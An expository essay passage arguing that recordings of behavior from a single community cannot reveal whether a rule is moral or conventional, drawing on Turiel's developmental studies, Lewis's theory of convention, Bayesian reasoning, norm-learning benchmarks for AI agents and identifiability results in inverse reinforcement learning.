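# Why observed behavior cannot reveal whether a regularity is moral or merely conventional

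## Moral rules, conventions and learning from demonstrations

Philosophers and psychologists sort some social rules into two kinds. Moral rules, such as the rule against injuring people, seem to hold everywhere, whatever anyone decides. Conventions, such as the rule about which side of the road to use, hold because a community has settled on them, and another community may have settled on something else. A driver in Ohio can follow both kinds within a few seconds, keeping to a convention when she stays in the right-hand lane and a moral rule when she brakes for a pedestrian who steps off the curb.

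Suppose someone watches her do this every day for a year. The watcher could be a child in the back seat or a computer that records the road, the pedals and the steering wheel. The watcher also sees thousands of other drivers, nearly all of whom do the same. Then the watcher has to drive in Britain, where braking for pedestrians is still a good habit but keeping right will end in a head-on collision. Anyone who already knows that keeping right is the convention knows to drop that habit. Could a watcher learn this from the driving alone, and if not, what else would the watcher need?

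In this section, a demonstration is a record of what someone did in a situation, without their reasons. A regularity is a pattern of behavior that nearly everyone in the observed group follows. A regime is a community with the rules and authorities in force there at a given time. For example, Ohio today is one regime and Britain today is another. Transfer means using what one learned in one setting to act in another.

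### Three ways to learn from a driver

The simplest learning program imitates the driver in the Ohio recordings. It learns which act goes with which situation, such as steering into the right lane on a two-lane road or braking when a person is ahead. Imitation works well as long as new situations resemble the recorded ones. The program does not infer what the driver was trying to achieve.

A second approach starts from the idea of a reward, which is a score for outcomes or acts. Often an engineer writes down the reward and lets a program search for the behavior that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. The program begins with the behavior, assumes that the person was trying to score well, and searches for a reward under which that behavior would have been a good choice. For the Ohio driver, the engineer might suppose a score of this form:

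score = −(minutes on the road) − *a* × (uses of the left lane) − *b* × (pedestrians struck)

The program has to estimate *a* and *b*. One morning the driver sits behind a tractor for two minutes although the left lane is empty. If using that lane would have saved those two minutes, *a* must be greater than 2. On another morning she loses five seconds braking for a pedestrian she would otherwise have hit, so *b* must be greater than one twelfth. Both are only lower bounds, and more dramatic recordings, such as one of a driver swerving into a ditch to avoid a child, would raise the bound on *b* much further. But even a large *b* measures only how much the driver will give up to avoid hitting someone. No term in the formula represents whether hitting people would become acceptable if Ohio repealed a law.

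A third learner looks for constraints, which are limits that a person will not cross no matter how large the reward. The engineer typically gives the program the goal, such as getting to work quickly, and the program looks for acts that would have served the goal better but that the driver never chose. It infers that something forbids these acts, which include both driving in the empty left lane and driving through the pedestrian.

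Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, describe an experiment in which three-year-olds learned a new convention just by happening to see a confident adult act on it, although the adult was neither performing for them nor teaching them. They also point out that a person who follows a norm may be committed to it or may only want to stay out of trouble, and an onlooker sees the same behavior either way.

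### Turiel's test

Psychologists who study the two kinds of rule mostly question people rather than rely on watching them. The method goes back to Elliot Turiel, who in the 1970s set out to refute a view held by Jean Piaget and by Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg. On Kohlberg's account, children between about two and a half and six have a single notion of wrongness, which amounts to little more than "the sort of thing that gets punished." Turiel suspected that even small children judge moral and conventional matters differently, and he needed a test to show which kind of judgment a child was making.

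The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces Turiel's test to two conditions that philosophers had proposed for moral judgments. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgments are universalizable, which Turiel took to mean that they apply to other people, places and times in similar circumstances. Alan Gewirth had argued that they are categorical, meaning that nobody escapes a moral obligation by pointing to personal wishes or institutional practices. Turiel turned each condition into a question a child could answer.

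The interviewer first tells a short story about a familiar misdeed and asks whether it was wrong. The interviewer then asks the authority question, which is whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher or principal allowed it, or if the school had no rule against it. The next question is whether it would be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time. Last, the interviewer asks for a reason. Hitting and wearing pajamas to school are common examples, and they typically get different answers.

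| Question | One child hits another | A child wears pajamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at another school or another time? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Why was it wrong? | It hurts; it is unfair | There is a rule; people don't do that here; you get into trouble |

Psychologists call the answers to the first three questions criterion judgments. If a child thinks an act is wrong even when authorities permit it, and wrong in other places too, researchers class the judgment as moral. If the child thinks the act is acceptable with permission and not wrong in other places, they class it as conventional.

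The wording of the authority question matters. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, showed children drawings of hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling. They asked whether the acts would be all right if the teacher did not see, if nobody had ever told the child that it was wrong, or if "all the teachers got together and said that kids could". A child might well answer the first and last versions differently, because being unseen is not the same as having permission. The last version is closest to the definition used from here on, which is that a rule is authority-dependent if breaking it would stop being wrong once the relevant authority or group dropped the rule. The other-place and other-time questions concern whether a rule is generalizable, meaning that breaking it would also be wrong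 in other places and at other times.

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, Turiel and other researchers ran many such studies. They compared moral violations, such as hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property, with conventional ones, such as chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling the teacher by her first name. The results overwhelmingly followed the pattern in the table, and most children showed it by their fourth birthday, often earlier. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports more than 100 studies in this tradition. The pattern also held for real events, not just invented stories. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1978) watched incidents in ten preschools and then interviewed children who had seen them. The children's view of an event as moral or conventional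 matched the researchers' classification in 83% of cases.

Children learn to distinguish moral from conventional misdeeds gradually. In *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues followed 70 American children, aged two and a half to four at the start, for a year. At the first interview, the children already distinguished the two kinds of misdeed on nearly every question, but only the older ones thought moral misdeeds deserved more punishment. Over the year, the children increasingly understood that moral wrongs are wrong even when no authority forbids them.

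One recent result fits the standard picture badly. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, had four-year-olds rate misdeeds on a nine-point scale from very, very bad to very, very nice. The children rated hitting and similar harms as clearly worse than pajamas at school and similar lapses. The researchers then asked 30 of the children whether an act they had called bad would be okay if the teacher said so. The children answered "not okay" for 70% of the harms and for 64% of the conventional lapses, a difference that chance could easily produce. The sample is small, and a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, although an earlier study with four-year-olds had come out the same way. Against the much larger body of older work it mostly suggests caution about the exact age. It also shows that a person can rank one act as far worse than another without treating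 the two as different in kind. How bad an act is and whether permission could excuse it are separate questions, just as the size of *b* in the driver's formula leaves open what would happen if the law changed. (Psychologists also dispute how well the test works for adults and for graver wrongs than those of the schoolyard.)

In another experiment, the moral and the conventional transgression were the same visible act. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, showed three-year-olds, four-year-olds and undergraduates a film of two women making drawings or clay figures. Half the viewers heard a narrator explain that each work belonged to its maker and that only the maker was allowed to destroy it. The other half heard that the works belonged to nobody and that the game was to tear them with a ruler or squash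 them with a block. Both films ended with the same scene, in which one woman uses her bare hands to start destroying the piece in front of the other. This act damages someone's property in the first film and breaks the rules of the game in the second.

At every age, viewers' pupils dilated differently during the two films, and viewers looked longer at the woman whose work was under attack than at the woman who merely sat by while the game was played wrongly, though she kept a neutral face in both. The researchers measured pupils at points about twelve seconds apart in the two films, so the comparison is not frame for frame. But viewers could only have learned which kind of wrong the final scene showed from what came earlier, when they heard the narrator and saw the first woman follow the rule.

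### What Lewis meant by a convention

Turiel took the idea of convention chiefly from the philosopher John Searle. The best-known philosophical account, David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), plays almost no part in the work of Turiel's school. Lewis begins with coordination problems, which are situations where each person's best act depends on what the others do and more than one combination of acts would work for everyone. On a winding two-lane road, it matters a great deal that all drivers keep to the same side, but hardly matters which side they choose.

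A convention, for Lewis, is a solution to such a problem that keeps itself going. I expect you to keep right, so I keep right; you have seen people like me keep right, so you expect it of me and do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the full definition. A regularity *R* in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if:

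1. everyone follows *R*;
2. everyone expects the others to follow *R*;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of acts in roughly the same order;
4. if all but one follow *R*, everyone wants the last person to follow it too;
5. there is another regularity *R′*, impossible to follow at the same time as *R*, that everyone would likewise want the last person to follow if all but one already did.

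All five must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow for occasional exceptions.

The fifth condition is what makes a convention arbitrary. Keeping right passes, because keeping left would have done as well; Lewis notes that Sweden kept left before 1967. Not running people over fails. The rival regularity would be one in which drivers do run over whoever is in the way, and no pedestrian would want the last careful driver to join in. (Which party should wait at a crossing with no lights is another matter. That detail could be settled either way, so even the braking has some convention mixed into it.)

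Police in Ohio fine drivers who keep left, but Lewis denies that this makes keeping right any less conventional. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver loses 1,000 in a likely collision and 100 if fined for keeping left. Even with the fine, the driver does best to keep to the side everyone else uses. If the others keep right, the driver loses nothing by keeping right, and avoiding a collision is reason enough to do so without the fine. If the others keep left, keeping left means losing 100 and keeping right means losing 1,000, so a sensible driver keeps left and pays the fine.

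Lewis and Turiel mean quite different things by "convention". In Turiel's sense, a rule is conventional for someone who judges that the proper authority could abolish it. Lewis's definition doesn't require an authority. In Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes, it became customary for the original caller to ring back. No official made that rule, and announcing its repeal would have changed nothing unless people came to expect something else of each other. Lewis's definition also doesn't require anyone to think that breaking a convention is wrong, which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, among others, considers a flaw.

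School rules, such as a ban on chewing gum, are often conventions by Turiel's test even though it is hard to see what coordination problem they solve. Critics such as Wayne Davis make the same complaint about fashion, since people mostly do not care how others dress. Lewis would count rules of dress as conventions only where everyone wants everyone to dress alike, and he excludes groups in which some members enjoy sneering at a badly dressed minority.

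Tyler Burge, another critic, imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. Burge held that their language is still a convention, because a different history could have given them another that served them equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the arbitrariness depends on the situation, not on what the participants think about it. If that is right, people can be wrong about which of their rules are conventions, and an interviewer who asks them will record their mistaken answers.

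From here on, "convention" means a rule that people treat as authority-dependent and local (Turiel's criteria) and that a different rule could have replaced (Lewis's criterion). "Moral rule" means a rule that people treat as authority-independent and generalizable.

### Moral in kind, and morally correct

That definition of a moral rule leaves out whether the rule is a good one. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished calling a judgment moral as opposed to immoral, which is to approve of it, from calling it moral as opposed to non-moral, which only sets it apart from judgments of law, taste, religion or prudence. An eighteenth-century gentleman might have held that refusing a duel was wrong for any man of honor in any country, whatever the law said. His judgment would be moral in the second sense, though most people today would say it was false. Conversely, a person who thinks that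 beating servants is wrong only where the law forbids it treats as a convention something that others would call a plain moral wrong.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in Turiel's tradition sometimes show that people judge an act in moral terms, then write as if they had shown the judgment to be true. The difference matters in practice for a child or a machine that learns from a community. Even a perfect learner that found out exactly which rules the people of Ohio treat as moral would still not know whether those people are right.

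Authority-dependence and generalizability are also distinct, because neither determines the other. Nucci and Turiel found in 1993 that orthodox Jewish children thought certain breaches of religious rules would stay wrong whatever the authorities said, but did not think them wrong for everyone everywhere. Shaun Nichols found in 2002 that American college students took the same view of a breach of etiquette. Conversely, driving through a red light is wrong in practically every country, but would stop being wrong if the traffic authorities all chose another color to mean stop.

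Both properties concern what would be true in different circumstances, such as if the teachers changed their minds or the same thing happened at another school. An interviewer can vary one circumstance at a time, by changing the teachers' ruling but not the school, or by moving the story to another school with the same rules. An observer can rarely separate them by traveling, because going from Ohio to Britain changes the country, the lawmakers and the neighbors all at once.

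## Why both kinds of rule predict the same behavior

Watching any number of drivers in Ohio cannot settle whether keeping right is a moral rule or a convention, because the watcher never sees what drivers do when the country, the lawmakers or the neighbors change.

Think of a rule as a function with three inputs: an act, the community in which someone does it, and the position the authorities there take on it. The output is "wrong" or "not wrong." Turiel's questions to children hold the act fixed and vary the other two inputs. Here are two functions that both forbid an Ohio driver to keep left:

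| Situation | Is keeping left wrong under the "everywhere" rule? | Is keeping left wrong under the "local" rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, where the law requires keeping right | Yes | Yes |
| Ohio, if the law changed to require keeping left | Yes | No |
| Britain, where the law requires keeping left | Yes | No |

The watcher recorded only the situation in the top row, where the two functions agree. The same table would apply to hitting a pedestrian. Any adult knows which column is right in that case, but nobody learned it by observing traffic.

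To get from a rule to a prediction about behavior, the watcher also needs an assumption about how reliably people obey. Suppose that 99% of the time, people avoid whatever the rule makes wrong. Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds between the two hypotheses:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(recordings | everywhere) / P(recordings | local)

The two probabilities in the fraction are called likelihoods. Each is the chance of getting exactly these recordings if its hypothesis were true. The functions have the same output in every recorded situation, so the likelihoods are equal, the fraction is 1, and the odds don't change.

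### A thousand drivers in Ohio and one in Britain

Say the watcher starts at 50:50 and records 1,000 drivers, of whom 990 keep right and 10 keep left. The probability of that exact sequence is 0.99^990 × 0.01^10, or about 5 in 10^25, under either hypothesis. Because it is the same for both, the odds stay at 50:50, and another million drivers would not change them. A watcher who started at 95:5 in favor of the local rule, perhaps from knowing something about roads, would finish at 95:5.

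The recordings are more probable, by a factor more than 270 digits long, under either rule than under the hypothesis that drivers choose a side by tossing a coin. The watcher can therefore be almost certain that Ohio drivers keep right, but learns nothing from the recordings about whether those drivers would keep right under another law.

Then the watcher sees one driver in Britain, who keeps left. If the everywhere rule were true, and Britons obeyed it as faithfully as Ohioans do, the chance of seeing this would be 1%. Under the local rule it is 99%, so this one driver lowers the odds on "keep right everywhere" from 50:50 to 1:99, whereas a million drivers in Ohio could not change them. This assumes the watcher knows which side British law requires. If the watcher thinks Britain was equally likely to have chosen either side, the chance under the local rule is 50% and the odds drop to 1:50.

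Programs that learn norms face the same limit. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a simulated world of orchards, a river and marked territories. It defines a norm as a function that takes the history of an agent's situations and acts and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. A newcomer assumes that the other agents share some set of norms and mostly comply. When the others keep passing up apples in someone else's territory, the newcomer raises the probability of a norm against taking them. Newcomers learn quickly this way. An engineer could add lawmakers to this world and let a norm depend on what they decide. But if the lawmakers never changed their minds, that norm and a version that didn't depend on them would classify every observed history alike, so the newcomer's observations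 would give it no evidence for one over the other.

The basic method in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) uses no probabilities. The program infers a person's goal, generates the other plans that would have reached it, and identifies what the person always avoids. If travelers from Aberdeen to Paris never change planes in London, although the connections exist, the program lists "do not pass through London" as a possible prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi note that people may comply out of rationality, fear of punishment or benevolence, but the program's output is the same in all three cases.

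### Moral rules and the rate of obedience

The example assumed that people obey both kinds of rule equally often. If they instead keep moral rules 99.9% of the time and conventions 99% of the time, the likelihoods differ, and observing 1,000 drivers is enough to tell the two kinds of rule apart. Ten lapses would be more than a million times as likely under a convention as under a moral rule, while exactly one lapse would be more than 800 times as likely under a moral rule.

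Obedience rates could distinguish moral rules from conventions only if people obeyed moral rules more reliably, and that is a bad assumption. Most people lie far more often than they drive on the wrong side of the road. A watcher who relied on obedience rates would conclude that driving on the right is a moral rule and honesty is a convention.

Harm to a third party and the risk of a penalty can also raise the rate at which people follow an invented rule. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) describes an experiment in which people moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finishing line. Each participant began with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions read "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green," but nothing stopped anyone from going straight through, and the participants knew that the fastest earned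 the most. In one set of trials, 55% waited. When running the light also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. A 10% risk of losing all the money for running the light made almost no further difference, but with a 90% risk, 78% waited.

A dollar for charity matters far less than a pedestrian's life, so these numbers do not show that harm matters little in general. But they do show that greater obedience may be the result of heavier enforcement. On real roads, the threat of a head-on collision helps to enforce keeping right, even without police.

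### What people give up to obey

A watcher may not be able to tell a moral rule from a conventional one by how much people give up to follow it. The Ohio driver loses time behind a tractor to stay in her lane, and would presumably wreck her car to avoid a child, but people also give up a surprising amount to follow a rule with no point. In the task with the made-up traffic light, Gächter and colleagues found that participants gave up 48% of their possible earnings on average. They compare this with dictator games, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with another and gives up 28% on average, and with tests of honesty, in which people forgo 75% of what they could gain by cheating.

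What a person will give up before breaking a rule shows how much priority they give it. Some philosophers proposed that moral rules are by definition the ones that override all others, and another proposal defined them as rules whose violation brings reproach from one's neighbors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no such proposal came close to winning general agreement. Anyone who adopts one of these definitions can identify moral rules from behavior to some extent, since sacrifice and reproach are both visible. But the definition would not tell the driver who is about to land in Britain whether the rule followed at home applies there. A soldier may die rather than surrender the regimental flag without thinking that soldiers elsewhere owe that flag anything, or that the army could not replace it with another.

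### Obedience when nobody is looking

A driver who waits at a red light at three in the morning, with no car or camera in sight, is not afraid of a fine, but she may not regard the rule as binding in itself either. Gächter and colleagues tested whether people would wait under similar conditions. Participants acted anonymously and, in the basic version, hurt nobody by running the light. Between 55% and 70% still waited, depending on whether the researchers had first checked that they understood what waiting would cost. The researchers got similar results with a more abstract task in which a circle had to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared.

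A more demanding test is whether people obey a rule when others do not. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm only if others who matter to them follow or approve of it. Moral norms are often considered unconditional. If so, the watcher could look for people who keep a rule while everyone around them breaks it.

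The traffic-light experiments included many of these people. When participants watched six others run the light, 55% still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody else. When the researchers asked participants to decide whether to wait depending on how many others obeyed, from almost none to almost all, nearly a quarter chose to wait at every level.

Those participants kept following a rule that an experimenter had just given them. Someone who follows a rule regardless of what other people do might still drop it if the authority did. If the experimenter had announced that the rule no longer applied, waiting would have cost the participants money for no purpose. Obeying a rule unwatched is good evidence of some motive besides fear of getting caught, such as habit, respect for rules or a sense of what others expect. But people can follow a convention for any of these reasons.

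### What ambulances reveal

Exceptions are harder to dismiss because they look like clues to the reason for a rule. Now and then the watcher sees an ambulance cross into the left lane, and the other drivers make room for it. If drivers leave their lanes to save a life, then lanes must be there for people's safety, and someone who knows what a rule is for is more likely to guess when it won't apply.

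*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment (2025)* recommends that AI systems treat many rules as stored answers to the question of what the people affected would agree to, so that the systems can work out a new answer when the stored one no longer fits. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer serve a purpose once the emergency is over.

The ambulance shows that saving a life takes priority over keeping right, and it suggests that the rule has a purpose. But we can add a fourth input to both functions in the table, whether there is an emergency, and have each permit the left lane when there is one. Both still give the same output for every car in Ohio. Exceptions do not distinguish conventions from moral rules either, since surgeons cut people open every day without casting doubt on the rule against injuring people.

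The purpose doesn't determine the scope either. Suppose the watcher correctly infers that keeping right prevents collisions. The right-hand side might be safer in itself, in which case the British are making a mistake, or either side might work as long as everyone uses the same one. A watcher who understands that a road and its mirror image are equally safe will favor the second explanation and do much better in Britain. But that understanding comes from geometry and physics, and the watcher could have had it before seeing any cars. It belongs in the prior odds, which the Ohio recordings don't change.

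### Pointless rules and serious punishment

So far the watcher has mostly studied people who obey the rules. The watcher might learn more from what happens to people who break them, if communities defend their moral rules more fiercely than their conventions.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that behavior reveals which kind of rule people are following. It calls a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and silly if it does not, though a silly rule may matter a great deal to the people who keep it. The paper imagines a machine that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, including the feathers, use only dark feathers and carry far more arrows than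 they need. On nine hunting trips they took 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun.

A program that looked only for what makes an arrow fly might leave out the dark, smoked feathers and so break an Awá rule. One Awá man makes longer arrows with brightly colored feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who keeps apart from village life. From the mockery, a program could learn that the Awá require dark feathers, but not whether they think other peoples should use them too.

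Enforcing silly rules can help members of a group learn how many others will stand up for the rules, according to a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the model, some bystanders punish every breach, whether the rule is silly or important, and the rest punish none. Silly rules give members more chances to see who punishes, with little at stake. In simulations of groups of 100, when signaling a readiness to punish took little effort, groups with many silly rules kept more of their members after a groundless loss of confidence. They also broke up sooner when the number of punishers had in fact fallen too low. When signaling took more effort, however, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

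Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found another benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight artificial agents collected berries in a simulated field. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, and no agent could see the effect. In some runs, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different color. They could then zap it to earn 15 points, and the zapped agent lost 35. In other runs, the researchers added an identical taboo on a harmless berry. Agents with both taboos learned to enforce and obey the rules faster and collected more reward overall, because the pointless taboo gave them practice in punishing.

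An observer in that field would see the same change of color and the same punishment for both berries. The agents can't tell the two rules apart any better than the observer can. Köster and colleagues argue that people, too, often have no way of knowing which of the many rules they follow are critical to their well-being.

Both studies are simulations that treat silly and important rules equally by design. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states that people punish breaches of silly rules just as seriously as breaches of rules that prevent real harm. This is surely too strong as a claim about all such rules, since courts nearly everywhere treat killing as worse than breaking a dress code. But even where the severity of punishment varies, it is a poor guide to a rule's scope. Tax evasion can put someone in prison, even though it would stop being wrong if the government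 abolished the tax, whereas betraying a friend's secret usually carries no penalty.

Punishment is useful for something else, which is telling a rule from a habit. Li and colleagues placed language models in simulated cafés, shops and other places, each with a hidden and arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. A red mark appeared on anyone who broke it. In a further test, the researchers gave all the other characters an additional habit that nobody punished. The model GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm. (Sanctions are not a perfect guide here. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement is a simple reaction to the unfamiliar, which makes people unfriendly toward whoever behaves unexpectedly. A frown may then mean only that the act was unusual.)

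The models struggled to find the norm. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven language models tested, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. The models learned most from their own punishments and almost nothing from seeing others comply. Li and colleagues also moved each model to a new floor plan to test whether it could still apply what it had learned, but they kept the same norm. Even a model with a perfect score would therefore have had no evidence of what to do in a café with different rules.

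*Reading the Room (2026)* uses 48 arbitrary norms, some adapted from instructions such as "write in more than 400 words," so that a language model cannot rely on what it learned in training. In Bayesian terms, this choice removes the helpful prior odds and leaves the model with only what it can learn from the community.

Silly rules are not the same as conventions. In this terminology, keeping right is an important rule because other drivers benefit directly, but it is still a convention. The Awá rules about feathers are silly, yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe them as moral principles for the Awá, who associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. Even an observer who could sort every rule by its effect on welfare would still have to work out which rules were moral and which were conventional.

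### Southwood on the grounds of a judgment

The philosopher Nicholas Southwood argues that moral and conventional judgments differ in people's reasons for them. In a review for the legal journal Jotwell, W. A. Edmundson explains that Southwood's 2011 article rejects two more familiar accounts. On what Southwood calls the Form View, moral judgments differ in their logical form, for instance by being universal or unconditional. On the Content View, they differ in subject matter: moral judgments are about respect for persons, say, and conventional ones about respect for tradition.

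Southwood objects that people can make a judgment with moral content for a conventional reason. Suppose two drivers both judge that they must not hit the man in the crosswalk, one because of what it would do to him and the other only because people here give way at crosswalks. On Southwood's own account, the Grounds View, moral judgments are "practice-independent" and conventional ones are "practice-dependent," so the first driver's judgment is moral and the second's, which rests on a social practice, is conventional.

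A practice can also affect a moral judgment indirectly, by creating the conditions in which a moral principle applies. A driver may keep right because it is wrong to endanger people and keeping left would endanger them while everyone else keeps right. Southwood would count her judgment as moral, since the practice supplies only the circumstances. Yet she would keep left in Britain on the same principle. Knowing a person's grounds therefore helps predict what she will do abroad, perhaps more than knowing that her judgment is moral.

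The recordings do not show the grounds of the drivers' judgments. For Southwood, these grounds are the considerations a person has in mind or would offer if pressed, and no one presses the drivers. Both drivers at the crosswalk brake at the same moment and equally hard. Their different grounds would affect their driving only if the practice changed, for instance if people in Ohio stopped giving way. Edmundson doubts whether the Grounds View gets every case right. A don at an Oxford dinner might defend the custom of passing the port to the left by appeal to some general value, without mentioning custom, and still seem to be making a conventional judgment. He would pass the port to the left whichever kind of judgment he was making.

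### Where the argument stops

The argument applies to recordings of behavior from a single regime. If two rules permit and forbid the same acts in every situation that arises there, and the watcher assumes that people would obey both equally well, then no number of recordings can change the odds between them. The watcher may still have good reasons to prefer one, but those reasons must come from outside the recordings. New roads or faster cars can reveal more about what drivers value, but they don't change the authorities' position.

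To show that a rule depends on the authorities, the recordings must include a change in the authorities' position on that rule, which can happen without anyone leaving Ohio. For example, when the speed limit drops at the edge of a town, drivers slow down at the sign and speed up again on the other side. If the road is otherwise the same, a watcher can learn from behavior alone that the proper speed depends on what the authorities have posted. Ohio has no signs that tell drivers to switch to the left for a few miles, so the recordings contain no comparable change for keeping right. Even a trip to Britain would not provide one for the rule against hitting pedestrians, because British law forbids that too.

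## What changing the physical environment can and cannot reveal

Suppose the recordings now show the same Ohio drivers on dry asphalt and on ice, in sports cars and in loaded trucks. The law is the same throughout, so the watcher still never sees how people drive under a different one. But the variety does help with a more basic problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which is that many different rewards explain the same behavior equally well.

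The simplest example is a reward that gives every act the same score in every situation. All driving is equally good under this reward, so it fits any driver's behavior. To exclude such rewards, engineers usually assume that people choose better acts more often, but never with certainty. In the standard version, called entropy regularization, the driver gets a small bonus for unpredictability on top of the reward. Her lapses then help reveal what she values, because an act she chooses 1% of the time must be worth less to her than one she chooses 10% of the time.

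Even with this assumption and unlimited recordings, some ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated the result and built on it. Choose any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. Then this reward produces exactly the behavior in the recordings:

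*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*) + *v*(*s*)

- *s* is a state, such as a car's lane and speed, and *a* is an act.
- π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the driver chooses act *a* in state *s*. The watcher can estimate it by counting.
- *T*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) is the probability that act *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and Σ adds up the terms for all possible next states. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. Ice changes them.
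- γ is the discount factor, the weight the driver gives to the next moment relative to this one. It is at least 0 and less than 1.
- λ is the size of the bonus for unpredictability. A driver with a large λ spreads her choices more evenly.
- *v*(*s*) is the arbitrary number. Under the resulting reward, it equals the total score, bonus included, that the driver can expect from state *s* onward.

The watcher knows or assumes everything on the right-hand side except *v*, so each choice of *v* gives one reward. With *n* states and *k* acts, a reward consists of *nk* numbers. The *k* probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the recordings supply only *k* − 1 independent numbers per state, or *n*(*k* − 1) in all, which leaves one number free for each state. On a road with 1,000 states and five acts, a reward consists of 5,000 numbers and the recordings supply 4,000 independent ones, so 1,000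 remain free.

### How ice tells two rewards apart

A road with only two states shows what this ambiguity amounts to. The driver is in either the right lane or the left lane, and at each moment she aims for one of them. On a dry road the car always goes where she aims. Whichever lane she is in, she aims right 99% of the time. If λ is 1 and γ is 0.9, both of these rewards produce exactly that behavior:

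| Situation and act | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| In the right lane, aims right | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| In the right lane, aims left | −4.6 | 0.5 |
| In the left lane, aims right | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| In the left lane, aims left | −4.6 | −4.6 |

Setting *v* to zero in both lanes gives Reward A, under which the driver dislikes the act of aiming left. Setting *v* to 5.1 in the right lane and 0 in the left gives Reward B, under which she dislikes being in the left lane, however she got there. On a dry road nobody could tell which reward she has, because aiming left always takes her into the left lane.

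When the road ices over, the car slides into the lane she didn't aim for one time in five. If she has reward A, only the aiming matters to her, so she still aims for the right lane 99% of the time. If she has reward B, steering now does less to keep her out of the left lane, so she aims for the right lane only about 94% of the time. A few hundred decisions on ice are enough to tell the two rewards apart.

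Changes in road conditions can help separate a driver's motives. A driver who goes 50 miles per hour on a dry road might like that speed, or she might think anything faster is unsafe. If she slows to 20 on ice, safety is at least part of the reason.

### Experts who share one reward

Cao and colleagues generalized this remedy. They considered two people who have the same reward but face different dynamics, or who give different weight to the future. If the two settings differ enough, the watcher can recover the reward up to a constant. (Nobody can find the constant from behavior, because adding three points to every act changes no one's choices.)

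Rolland and colleagues found a way to check whether two settings differ enough. They wrote the formula for *r* once for each person and set the two versions equal, since the reward is the same. The result is a set of linear equations, one for each combination of a state and an act. The unknowns are the two functions *v*¹ and *v*², which makes 2|*S*| numbers, where |*S*| is the number of states. The coefficients form a matrix with one block of rows for each act *a*:

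[ *I* − γ₁*T*¹ₐ   *I* − γ₂*T*²ₐ ]

Here *T*¹ₐ and *T*²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for act *a* in the two settings, and *I* is the identity matrix. The rank of the whole matrix is the number of independent equations. The watcher can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|*S*| − 1, which is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant stays undetermined. In the two-lane example, the dry and icy roads together give the required rank of 3. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 random examples with 18 states and five acts, and the rank was the required 35 every time.

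A watcher who only wants to act well in one new setting needs less information. Suppose that several rewards fit the behavior of the people in settings 1 and 2. If watching a third person in setting 3 would not rule out any of these rewards, then they all lead to the same behavior there, and the watcher can use any of them. Rolland and colleagues proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Adding the third person adds |*S*| unknowns, and the condition holds when the rank of the matrix also rises by exactly |*S*|.

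The test used a simulated grid where wind pushes the traveler around. The program could not recover the full reward however many experts it watched, for a reason explained below. But after watching four experts, each under a different mixture of winds, it could plan perfectly for other mixtures.

### Small differences and large errors

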